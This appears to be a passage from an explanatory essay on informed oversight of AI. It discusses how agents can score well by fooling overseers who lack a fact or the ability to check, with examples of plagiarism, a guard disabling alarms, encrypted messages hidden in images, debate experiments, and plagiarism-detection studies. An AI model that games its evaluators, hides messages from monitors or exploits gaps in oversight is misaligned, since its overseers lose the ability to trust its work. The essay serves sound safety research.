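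So if ability includes unlimited computing power, an overseer that is missing a fact often just lacks the ability to work it out. The difference between the two gaps is then one of degree. The more work a short, checkable fact would save, the more reasonable it is to call the failure an information gap. Knowing the title of the copied source cuts up to 10 million comparisons to one. A hint about the Go move might save the professionals some analysis, but they would still have most of the game tree to search.

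An overseer that searches everything also needs far more computation than the agent. Christiano accepts an overseer that uses ten times as much computation as the agent, provided that it scores fewer than one in ten of the agent's attempts. If comparing a novel with one book takes about as much computation as writing a disguised copy, an overseer that reads the whole library for each novel uses 10 million times as much as the agent. By the same rule, it would have to score fewer than one attempt in 10 million. It would also miss any source that isn't in the library, such as an unpublished manuscript.

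The effort of searching complicates the distinction Taylor and colleagues draw between informed oversight and oversight that merely takes a lot of resources. In the second case, each score is correct, but you can't get many of them. With the copied novel, each score is wrong, so collecting more doesn't help. If a hundred readers without the title each give the copy about 8 out of 10, the average is still about 8. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from reader to reader, but these readers all make the same mistake for the same reason.

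However, 10,000 readers could divide the library between them, with 1,000 books each, and find the source every time. About 3,300 would find it one time in three, the rate at which copying stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. Detecting the copied novel is therefore a matter of expense. Taylor and colleagues also give a cryptographic example in which more readers wouldn't help.

### What "more capable" means

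Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in online discussions of AI safety, told Christiano that he had never really understood why informed oversight mattered. He didn't see why it was important for an AI system to create original art, and he asked for a higher-stakes example.

Christiano answered with the example of the network guard described earlier, which earns the same reward for disabling the alarms as for stopping the attackers. The same problem could arise if the network's owner wanted an agent to make her rich, because the agent might convince her that she has resources that don't exist.

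The owner of the computer system may be able to see everything the agent sees, including every bit of network traffic. But Christiano points out that she learns almost nothing from the raw bits if she doesn't understand them, and that innocuous-looking traffic can cause a lot of trouble. If the agent's trick depends on one command that switches off an alarm, a single fact would expose it, just as the title of the copied novel would expose the plagiarism. But the agent may have learned thousands of small patterns in network traffic that nobody could sum up in a sentence. Christiano thinks hints aren't enough to expose this kind of knowledge. The owner would then be more like the Go professionals than the reader of the novel.

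Dai also wondered how the agent could know more than its overseer. Dai had understood the training step in iterated amplification to produce a faster but less capable version of the overseer, which is a team of a person and AI assistants. Christiano replied that informed oversight is the part of the scheme meant to make the overseer more capable "in the stronger sense of knowing every particular thing the agent knows".

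The agent gets its extra knowledge from training. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights to improve its results, favours weights that help the agent reason successfully about the world. Dai suspected that the agent therefore has a kind of memory of its past training, while the overseer starts each judgement from a fixed state of knowledge. He suggested giving the overseer access to the training data. Christiano agreed that this offers some hope, but saw no guarantee that the overseer would use the data as effectively as the agent had. If the agent was trained on the library, the reader of the novel is in the same position, because even with access to the books the reader may not use them as well as the agent did.

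Christiano doesn't think every trained system knows things its overseer doesn't. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that the person using it doesn't, although running it is much easier than designing the same model by hand. He also distinguishes knowing what a system knows from fully understanding how it works, which Dai had compared to reverse engineering. To recognize the plagiarism, the reader doesn't need to know how the agent's network produces sentences, only that the plot came from a particular book.

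Another participant offered lobbying and spy films as real-life examples of an agent finding bad plans that the overseer won't recognise. Dai objected that lobbyists and spies have advantages that the agent in iterated amplification is supposed to lack. A lobbyist knows details that the politician doesn't and has more time to think about the issue. A counterintelligence officer sees little of what a spy does and has to watch many other suspicious people. But the overseer in Christiano's scheme sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The other participant conceded that the analogy was imperfect and was unsure what would happen when the overseer was more powerful than the agent. The copied novel is a better analogy for that case, because the reader has the agent's library, more intelligence and more time, and she still doesn't recognise the copy.

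Dai made another objection that is harder to answer. He asked whether an overseer acting without an agent wouldn't make the same mistakes. Christiano thought not, because someone who makes sophisticated decisions understands why they work, unless they find a good action by luck or through a very powerful search. But people also do things simply because they have worked before. Dai imagined using an imperfect detector of network attacks while trying many ways to protect his network. One of them happens to make the detector report "no attack" during an attack, so he does more of it.

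Nobody in this story knows more than Dai, yet he ends up relying on a defence that doesn't work. Christiano had already accepted that reasoning from past success carries these risks but is too important to leave out. The basic problem therefore seems to be selecting actions by an imperfect measure. It gets worse when an agent knows more than its overseer, or when anything else increases the number of actions tried. Dai also proposed rewarding only what the overseer understands, which would change the rules without closing the gap.

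### Epistemic dominance

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define the stronger sense of "more capable" precisely. He first considers calling the overseer better informed than the agent if its estimate of every quantity is more accurate. But this is impossible to achieve, because learning something true can make an estimate worse. For example, if the reader discovers that the hero of an original novel has the same unusual surname as the hero of an older book, she'll become more suspicious, and her estimate of the novel's originality will become less accurate.

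Christiano's definition depends instead on whom an observer would trust. Let 𝔼¹ be the overseer's expectations, 𝔼² the agent's, and 𝔼 our own. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's, from our point of view, if for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

X could be the value of a novel out of 10, which is bounded because it can't exceed 10. Φ is something we learn about the overseer's and the agent's beliefs, such as "the overseer's estimate of X is above 8, and the agent's is below 1". Φ is "nice" if, roughly, it is simple and we could confirm it by looking at finitely many of their estimates with limited precision. The left side is our own estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is the estimate we then expect the overseer to have. If the two sides are always equal, we trust the overseer whatever we learn about its beliefs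 and the agent's.

The reader fails this test. Suppose a copied novel has a sound plot, and she gives it 8.1 because she assumes that one ambitious novel in ten is a copy. The agent knows it's a copy and values it at 0. If we learn that her estimate is above 8 and the agent's is below 1, we'll suspect that the agent knows something bad about the novel. Our estimate of the novel's value will be close to 0, while we still expect her score to be above 8. If we hadn't learned their estimates, our estimate of the novel's value would have equaled the score we expected from her, because her scores are right on average.

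The agent's beliefs don't dominate the reader's either. If an honest novel has a plot that the agent can't judge, and we learn that the agent values it at 6 and the reader at 9, we'll trust the reader.

For Christiano, the overseer epistemically dominates the agent only if the overseer's answers dominate every set of beliefs we could reasonably attribute to the agent, including those we infer from its behaviour.

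Epistemic dominance covers both kinds of gap. Christiano is particularly interested in the different inferences that two parties can draw from the same data. The Go professionals see the same board as the program but don't dominate it, because if we learn that the program rates a move highly and the professionals call it a mistake, we'll side with the program. If an overseer doesn't dominate an agent, that doesn't tell you whether time, skill or a fact would help, so dominance doesn't replace the three tests.

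The standard is demanding because it applies even to knowledge that nobody can explain. Christiano imagines a computation that searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of pictures correctly, then uses that program on a new picture. We would expect the new label to be right because the program has worked before, so an overseer that ignored the label wouldn't dominate the computation. If the program works by deduction from a few rules, the overseer may be able to match it by following the same deductions, seeing that the rules predict the training data well, concluding that they are probably true, and applying them itself.

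A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder for an overseer to keep up with. If Alice and Bob are in the room, we might attribute beliefs about them to the simulation, although it represents only atoms. The overseer would have to identify which patterns of atoms correspond to facts about people. The same difficulty arises with the agent that copies paintings from memory.

Training causes a further problem because it tries many works and reinforces those that score well. Even if we don't expect any particular work to fool the overseer, one of a very large number might. Christiano responds by applying the definition to the whole process, including the selection, so that the overseer has to be better informed than both the training procedure and the agent it produces.

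### Experiments on the two gaps

Some researchers have built artificial versions of both gaps with AI systems as judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used nine tasks, each with 128 two-choice questions, and mainly compared debate with consultancy. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The judges, most of them weaker than the debaters, then chose an answer.

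Three of the tasks had an information gap. The debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, and they could quote passages from it, which a program checked against the original. The other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions with images, had no hidden text, so the judge was at a disadvantage only in ability or general knowledge. One set of very difficult science questions appeared in both forms, and in the version with an information gap, the debaters had an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

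With the information gap, every judge did best when it could read the article. Even Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better with the article, though it gained nothing from debate compared with answering without the article. The other judges did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. Kenton and colleagues also report that judges in an earlier experiment on one of the reading tasks did better with the verified quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, which suggests that the facts mattered more than the arguments.

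When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only tasks among these, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037; chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in 100). The difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro wasn't statistically significant, and Gemma 7B did worse. These models are now far behind the best ones, so the results are more useful for comparing the two gaps than for measuring what AI judges can do.

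Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge lacked the skill to use that information. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and only one of them had a question that couldn't be settled without outside information. Most of the other errors in this group came from ambiguous questions, and a few came from poor debating, faulty logic or an inattentive judge.

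The hidden article is only a rough model of the copied novel. The judges knew the article existed, and each debater had a reason to quote the passages that helped its side. The agent that copied the novel has no opponent and gains nothing by naming the source.

A judge can also lack a useful fact when nothing is hidden from it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer. A strong model proposed the answer, and a critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. The paper compares this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. It scores the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

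| Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved by proposer alone | Solved by judge alone | Change in judge's macro-F1 with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
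| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, and the gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge doesn't explain which ones. Qwen3.5-35B outperformed its judge by 13 points but didn't help as a critic, while Qwen3.5-122B outperformed its judge by less than 9 points and helped a lot. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked answers much less often once it had a critic.

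When the critic did help, almost all of the benefit came from its first statement, and further argument had no measurable effect. For example, the critic could point to an input that makes a program fail, like the counterexample to Euler's conjecture. The judge could have found the input itself, but checking one is much easier than searching for one. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and they didn't test subjects such as creative writing, where no program can confirm the right answer.

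In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people and AI judges. They hid no text from anyone and relied on the debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, being more capable than the judges. Each person chose between two statements about a scientific or technological topic that few people know well, read a debate and then chose again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Their initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing partly because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Consultancy produced no improvement.

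When the researchers didn't give the AI judges a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. These judges already knew most of the answers, so the debates could correct few mistakes but could cause many new ones.

Carro and colleagues chose this design because they wanted a broader capability gap than the one created by giving only one side access to an article. But they recruited non-experts, and one of the topics was supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks no such aircraft ever existed will probably misjudge a statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s, and could correct the mistake by looking up one fact. So at least part of the gap in the human experiments was an information gap, although nobody had hidden anything.

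## Are there cases where no realistic amount of ability would help?

An overseer with enough computing power could find the source of the copied novel, because the library holds a limited number of books. For some other tasks, judging the work would take more computation than anyone could carry out. jessicat gives four small examples: a Sudoku, two puzzles about a function that is hard to reverse, and a picture of a cat. In some of them the overseer can solve this by asking to see more of the agent's work, but in others an honest agent has nothing more to show.

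### When the agent can justify its work

In jessicat's Sudoku example, the agent has to fill in part of a grid, and U(y) is high if that part belongs to some full solution. The agent solves the whole puzzle and submits only some of the squares. The puzzle needs to have many solutions, because if it had only one, like a newspaper Sudoku, the overseer could solve it and compare. The overseer can find solutions of its own, but most of them won't match the agent's squares, and a mismatch doesn't show that the agent is wrong.

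The overseer could instead look for a solution that includes the agent's squares. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second on the usual nine-by-nine grid. But a Sudoku grid can be any size, and with every known method the worst-case work grows exponentially with the size. On a large enough grid, the overseer couldn't tell a correct partial solution from one with a subtle mistake, and would have to score them about equally.

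The overseer can avoid this by asking for the complete solution. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives Sudoku as an example of a puzzle that takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. On a standard 9×9 grid, the overseer only has to confirm that the agent kept the clues and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. An honest agent has already solved the puzzle, so the request adds almost no work for it.

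Another of jessicat's examples uses a one-way function, O, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. One such function is SHA-256, which turns any string into 256 bits. U(y) is high if y = O(111x), where 111x is the string 111 followed by some other string x. The agent can pick an x, apply the function and submit the result. The overseer sees 256 bits that look random, just as they would if a lazy agent had made them up.

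If x is 128 bits long, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Nobody has found a much faster method or proved that none exists. If the overseer judges y alone, it has to give honest and made-up strings the same score on average. If it also asks for x, it can compute the function once to check it and give 0 to any string that comes without a working x.

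Factoring is similar. In a comment on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, a reader suggests the task of producing a semiprime, the product of exactly two primes. Making one is easy, but checking it means factoring it. If the primes have 1,000 digits each, finding them is practically impossible, according to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. So the overseer should ask for the two primes along with the number.

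### When an honest agent has nothing to show

jessicat's other puzzle about a one-way function reverses the goal. U(y) is now high if y does not equal O(111x) for any short x. The agent should simply generate a random string, which will almost certainly qualify. If "short" means 128 bits, the chance of hitting a forbidden string by accident is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. An agent that breaks the rule picks a short x and submits O(111x). The overseer sees random-looking bits in both cases.

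Asking the agent for more information doesn't help in this case. An honest agent has no x to reveal, and it would have to rule out every possible x to show that none exists. It isn't even completely certain that its string follows the rule, since it knows only how it made the string. An agent that broke the rule could prove that it did by revealing x, but it has no reason to.

In the cat picture example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that don't contain secret messages. The agent may have hidden a message for a third party, encrypted so that only the third party can read it. The agent knows whether it did this, but if the encryption is good, the overseer can't tell a picture with a message from one without. Taylor and colleagues consider this example less plausible than the copied novel, but say it makes the difficulty particularly clear.

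jessicat concludes that the overseer has to give all cat pictures the same score. Strictly, it can still reward better drawings of cats. But pictures with messages can't score noticeably lower on average than otherwise similar pictures without them. If they did, anyone could detect hidden messages by running the overseer on a large batch of pictures and looking at the scores, and the encryption would be broken. So a more intelligent overseer is no better off unless it is intelligent enough to break the encryption.

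The copied novel earns more than the agent's own work, which encourages copying. Equal scores neither encourage nor discourage hiding messages, so if anything else in the agent's training favoured sending them, the overseer's reward wouldn't stop it.

jessicat considers rewarding the agent for choosing its picture in a provably random way. The overseer could supply the random numbers and check that the agent used them, which would leave the agent no freedom to encode anything. jessicat doubts that the idea extends to very different problems, and it clearly wouldn't suit a novelist, whose work depends on deliberate choices. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists how to detect hidden messages and when monitoring can fail among its open research problems.

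### Which answer has a short proof?

The comment on jessicat's page about hidden messages divides the four examples by what the agent could prove. If the agent submits part of a Sudoku solution, or a string that should equal O(111x), it can justify its answer, and the overseer can easily give it a reason to do so. With the cat picture and the string that shouldn't equal O(111x), the agent can prove only that its work is bad.

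Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions in a similar way. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does this partial Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP, because a completed grid proves the answer is yes. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" has such a proof. "Is this picture free of hidden messages?" resembles a co-NP problem, because revealing the message proves the answer is no. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in co-NP are not in NP, though nobody has proved it.

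Both puzzles about the one-way function ask whether a suitable x exists, so the overseer's position depends on which answer it wants to reward.

Some questions have short proofs whether the answer is yes or no. For example, a list of a number's prime factors shows whether it is a semiprime, since computers can quickly test whether each factor is prime. Other questions, probably including whether a Go move wins, seem to have no short proof in either direction. A comment on Wentworth's post suggests that checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to take over the world may be one of these harder questions.

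A conversation can sometimes take the place of a short proof. An audience member at Jan Leike's 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* described a result from 1990. If a checker can ask follow-up questions and choose some of them at random, a sufficiently powerful partner can convince it of claims that have no known short proof, such as that White can force a win at chess (if that is true). In principle, such a conversation could also show that a string has no suitable x. But with the known methods, the partner would have to do a calculation covering all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, whereas the honest agent has only generated some random bits.

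### Where plagiarism belongs

| Work the overseer wants | Short proof that it is good | Short proof that it is bad | Search if the agent doesn't help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of a Sudoku solution | The full solution | None known in general | Grows exponentially with the grid |
| A string equal to O(111x) | x | None known | 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings |
| A string not equal to O(111x) | None known | x | 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings |
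| A cat picture with no hidden message | None known | The message | Breaking the encryption |
| An original novel | None | The title of the source | 10 million comparisons |

The original novel has the same pattern of proofs as the cat picture, but it does have a long proof of originality, a record of 10 million comparisons that found no copying. That is a lot for a person to read, but trying every x would take more than 10³¹ times as many steps.

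Each new book in the library adds one comparison to the overseer's search, whereas each extra bit in x doubles the number of strings the overseer has to try. Adding a bit takes the agent almost no extra work, so it can always choose an x too long for a faster overseer to find. An agent that copies a book can't make the library bigger.

If a novel copies from several books, a reader who can recognise material from each book on its own will find every source by going through the library once. The search would be harder if she could see the copying only with three particular books side by side, because she would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ sets of three to try. But it is hard to imagine readers calling such a novel plagiarised.

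Wei points out that doing some work in advance can make checking much easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. A search index does the same for checking a text against a library of books. The equivalent for the one-way function would be a table of O(111x) for every x, which would have 3.4 × 10³⁸ entries.

Saunders's description of the plagiarism example fits this scheme: an analysis counts as forbidden if some set of library books would lead the overseer to recognise it as plagiarised. In a more general version, the advice could be any text up to some maximum length. Saunders warns that this could include strange texts, such as ones that convince the overseer that every safe action is forbidden. A book title doesn't carry this risk, because the overseer can check it for herself.

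The commenter on jessicat's page expects most real decisions to involve many arguments on both sides, and asks how the overseer can learn the ones against the agent's work. The agent knows them best but loses reward by revealing them. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's idea of also rewarding the agent for an informative explanation, and finds that it has problems when a good explanation would lower the work's score.

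### Is checking easier than producing?

These examples are awkward for the popular principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that it holds in many domains. If it does, people with AI assistants have an advantage over similarly capable AI systems they supervise, and can go on to supervise harder and harder tasks.

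Leike gives a wide range of evidence that evaluating work is often easier than doing it. Many problems in computer science have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies assess their employees in much less time than the employees spend working.

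The most precise evidence comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write, and its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it between them. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, but they would have agreed 62.5% of the time if each had accepted a random quarter of the papers. Their agreement also doesn't show that they would catch plagiarism, because both might well accept the same copied paper if neither had the source.

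Leike acknowledges some exceptions. It's easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is yours, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise that some data is an encrypted dog. An audience member at Leike's talk pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because forging one without the secret key is very hard but anyone can check one. Leike had just said that the real question is whether the principle fails for the things we're interested in. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he claims only that the principle holds "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

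He also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and a person who didn't know this was possible would find nothing wrong with the code. If an evaluator can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

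Plagiarism exposes a different weakness in the principle, which compares the effort of doing good work with the effort of judging it. Novels support Leike here, since a good one can take years to write and a reader can judge it in a few days. But training rewards whatever scores well, and copying scores well with much less effort than original writing. So the overseer has an advantage only if catching a copy is easier than making one.

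Wentworth objects that the principle appeals to people because they usually think of problems in NP, which are a biased sample because their solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it stops. An unlimited supply of ordinary computers wouldn't change this, so the problem is even harder than searching for x.

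One reply to Wentworth is that the overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can ask for one that obviously stops and send back anything doubtful, which works because useful programs can often be written in a way that makes them easy to check. But a reader who sent back every novel that wasn't obviously original would end up with the plain story set in her own office instead of the ambitious historical novel, even when the historical novel was original and better.

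Another reply is that flaws are usually easy to confirm once somebody points them out. The commenter looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that a layperson could quickly recognise the trick once it was explained. The copied novel fits this pattern well. But another commenter objects that confirming individual flaws doesn't show that none remain. If an assistant searches for a novel's source and finds nothing, the reader's confidence that the novel is original should depend on how often such searches find a source when there is one.

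Wentworth adds that catching fraud is easier than committing it only if nobody expects to catch most of it. The first commenter accepts this, but thinks a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. This could well be true for the copied novel, since finding one copy in three was enough to make honest work more rewarding than copying in the earlier example. For the encrypted message, the overseer's chance of finding proof stays close to zero however much effort it puts into looking.

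## How well do human judges and text-matching tools catch copying?

In the earlier example, the agent no longer gains by copying once the reader catches about one copy in three. It's hard to know what share real judges catch, because nobody can count the copies they miss. Researchers can measure it by planting copies themselves.

### Published articles submitted a second time

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, resubmitted 12 articles to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. The articles were by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, and each came from a different respected journal that rejected about 80% of submissions. Peters and Ceci replaced the original names and universities with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential.

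Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the copying. These copies should have been much easier to spot than a disguised novel, because the text was almost unchanged and the readers knew the subject. Several people read each article, so the journals did better than individual readers and stopped three of the 12 copies, or one in four. That is slightly below the break-even rate of one in three, but with only 12 articles, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57% (a 95% confidence interval).

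Experts can miss a copy of recent work in their own field, perhaps because they have never read the original. Only about 200 psychologists read any given study in the first 60 days after it appeared in print, according to a survey cited in Kupfersmid (1988).

The other nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 reviewers advised against publication, often because of "serious methodological flaws". The copied articles therefore did worse than ordinary submissions, with one in 12 accepted compared with about one in five. The reader of the copied novel is a better judge than these reviewers, since she always gives a good text a high score.

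Training on these verdicts could still encourage copying, however. Peters and Ceci submitted each article only once, but an agent could keep submitting copies. It would get no reward for the three that the journals recognised or the eight that they judged poor, and would learn to produce more like the twelfth, which they accepted.

Ceci and Peters (1982) say in *Peer Review*, a magazine article about the study, that the experiment was meant to test for a "halo" effect, in which reviewers think better of work from people or institutions they recognise. Copying wasn't its main subject. (They also count 13 articles rather than 12.) The rejections alone are weak evidence of a halo. If the journals had rejected 80% of whatever they received, they would have turned down at least eight of the nine articles 44% of the time. But these articles had already passed review, and they did no better than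 ordinary submissions. The loss of a prestigious name could explain that, but so could luck, if reviewers often disagree about the same article. The economist Chris Blattman suggests on his blog that the second set of reviewers might have been right, since he wouldn't be surprised if the typical psychology paper had flawed methods. He adds that psychologists often publish studies with samples of 18, the size of this one.

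In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary in the same journal, Armstrong (1982) criticises peer review more broadly. He derives an "author's formula" for getting papers accepted from a review of research on scientific journals. According to this formula, authors should avoid important problems, surprising results, simple methods and clear writing, and they shouldn't challenge existing beliefs or disclose everything they did. If he is right, an agent trained on reviewers' decisions could learn to write bad papers without copying anything.

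### A spy novel made from other spy novels

On 3 November 2011, a Little, Brown imprint published *Assassin of Secrets*, a thriller by the poet Quentin Rowan under the pen name Q.R. Markham. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found it quirky and entertaining. It had starred reviews from two trade magazines and endorsements from respected thriller writers, according to Readers Entertainment's *Q.R. Markham Assassin of Secrets Faces Massive Plagirism Charges*. But Rowan had apparently blended the work of about a dozen spy writers, including Charles McCarry and Graham Greene, according to the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2011).

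The reviewers and endorsers missed the copying. James Bond fans noticed it and posted comparisons on an online forum, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Assassin of Secrets' plagiarism charges*. Some of the passages came from a Bond novel by John Gardner, who wrote authorised sequels to Ian Fleming's books. Publishers Weekly reported that an anonymous source alerted Little, Brown, which had 6,500 copies in print. The Los Angeles Times' *Mulholland Books pulls 'Assassin of Secrets' over copied passages* (2011) reports that the publisher investigated, concluded that Rowan had lifted the passages, and recalled the book. The recall came less than a week after publication.

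One of the endorsers was the British thriller writer Jeremy Duns, who had also just interviewed Rowan for his blog. Duns (2011) writes there that after he came across the accusation on a Bond forum, he looked at the book again and quickly found more copied passages. He was presumably just as good a judge of thrillers before he read the forum, but now he knew one of the sources. This is close to the information gap in the plagiarism example, although Duns also read more carefully the second time, which may partly explain why he found the copying.

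The fans knew the Bond novels very well, so they didn't need to be better critics than the reviewers to spot the copying. Rowan also copied from many popular books, which gave many people a chance to recognise something. Copying a single forgotten novel would probably have been safer for him.

*Assassin of Secrets* had thousands of potential readers, whereas only one person reads the agent's novel before it earns its reward. Rowan already had his publishing contract and good reviews by the time the fans exposed him. We also can't use his case to estimate how often copying succeeds, since we know about it only because he was caught. The Scholarly Kitchen reports that checks on his earlier work found a lot of copying too, which suggests that other editors had missed it.

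### Commercial text-matching tools

Software might have caught Rowan sooner. For *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (2020), Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues tested 15 web-based tools on deliberately plagiarised documents in eight languages. They copied text from Wikipedia, open-access papers, online articles and student theses, leaving some of it unchanged and altering the rest by replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing or translating.

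Two or three members of the team read each tool's report and scored it from 0 to 5. A 5 meant the tool had marked all or almost all of the copied text, a 3 meant more than half, and a 0 meant one sentence or less.

| Type of copying | Average score of the 15 tools | Best tool's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pasted unchanged | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Paraphrased by hand | 1.1 | 1.7 |
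| Translated | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The best tool scored only 3.2 on unchanged text, although the best score on text pasted from Wikipedia was a perfect 5.0. The tools did worse on other material probably because they hadn't indexed all of it. Only one found a Czech student thesis from 2010 that was publicly available on a university website, only one found an open-access book in Turkish, and none found a Slovak paper in an open-access journal. Paywalls weren't the reason, because the researchers had deliberately left out sources with restricted access. An agent could therefore copy an obscure enough source word for word without these tools detecting it.

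Paraphrased text was much harder for the tools, and the best score was only 2.8 even when the text came from Wikipedia. In the translated documents, most tools matched nothing except the references, which look much the same in any language. References that a copyist leaves in can therefore give a small clue to the source. Akademia did best on translations and was the only tool that analysed meaning, but its database was much smaller than the others'.

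These scores measure how much copied text a tool marked, not the probability that it detects a copied document. A tool that marks one paragraph in ten may still lead a teacher to open the source and read the rest. The comparison also calls for some caution, because only 20 of the 63 companies contacted agreed to take part, and the tools may have improved since 2019. Several of the researchers help to organise conferences that receive money from Turnitin, Urkund, PlagScan and StrikePlagiarism.com, four of the stronger tools in the test, though they say this didn't influence the research.

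Foltýnek and colleagues were imitating students, and assumed that very few students use advanced methods of disguise. But training favours whichever disguise passes more checks, so when an agent is trained against one of these tools, the tool's score in its worst category matters more than its average. Suppose a tool catches 95% of pasted copies and 5% of translated ones. If the agent starts by producing equal numbers of each, the tool catches half of all the copies. As translation takes over, that falls to about 5%.

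### Searching for a source

A tool can miss a copy because it didn't find the source, or because it compared the two texts and didn't detect the resemblance. PAN, a series of research competitions, has tested searching for sources and comparing texts separately since 2012. In the earlier competitions, the organisers hoped that programs would first search for likely sources and then compare them with the suspicious document. *Overview of the 6th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Hagen and colleagues, 2014) explains that competitors skipped the search and compared every pair of documents, even when there were tens of thousands.

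For the search task, 27 people wrote 297 essays averaging 5,700 words. Each writer used a search engine to find web pages on a given topic and reused text from them. The programs then had to find those pages in a collection of about a billion, half of them in English. A typical program split an essay into chunks, picked distinctive words from each chunk, sent them to a search engine and downloaded the most promising results.

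*Source Retrieval for Plagiarism Detection from Large Web Corpora* (Hagen, Potthast and Stein, 2015) compares 19 programs from three years of the competition, using 99 of the essays. The best program found 59% of an essay's sources on average, and the median program found 40%. None of the 2015 programs did better than the best one from 2013.

But a judge needs to find only one source to know that an essay contains copied text. The median program found at least one source for 92 of the 99 essays, and the best program did so for all of them. If one source were enough to give the essay a 0, copying would not be worthwhile against any of these programs, since even the worst found a source for about two thirds of the essays.

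Copying was easier to find in this test than it would be for the overseer in the plagiarism example, for two reasons. The programs could use the same search engine the writers had used to find their material, whereas an agent that copies from memory doesn't use one. The writers had also finished their essays before the competition tested any of the 19 programs, so they couldn't learn which kinds of copying the programs missed.

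The programs also missed different sources, so together they would have found 85% of them, compared with 59% for the best program alone. The hundred readers in the earlier example, by contrast, all overrate the copied novel for the same reason. But the best program downloaded more than 5,000 pages per essay, and only about one in a hundred was a real source. Hagen and colleagues don't think this is a serious obstacle, since software could probably compare an essay with several thousand pages in a couple of minutes. The overseer's limit of 1,000 comparisons is much tighter for a human reader than for a machine.

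These programs are old, and newer ones, such as Guo and colleagues' search, look for similar meaning as well as shared words. But Guo and colleagues tested theirs on a collection thousands of times smaller.

### Comparing a text with a known source

In PAN's other task, the program receives the suspicious document and a possible source, and has to mark the passages they share. It is in the position of a reader who already knows the title of the original novel. The organisers made the copied passages automatically. *STEREO* (2021), a study of reused text in scientific papers, says they were disguised by shuffling, adding, deleting and replacing words at random, by translating a passage into another language and back, or by using a summary written by a person.

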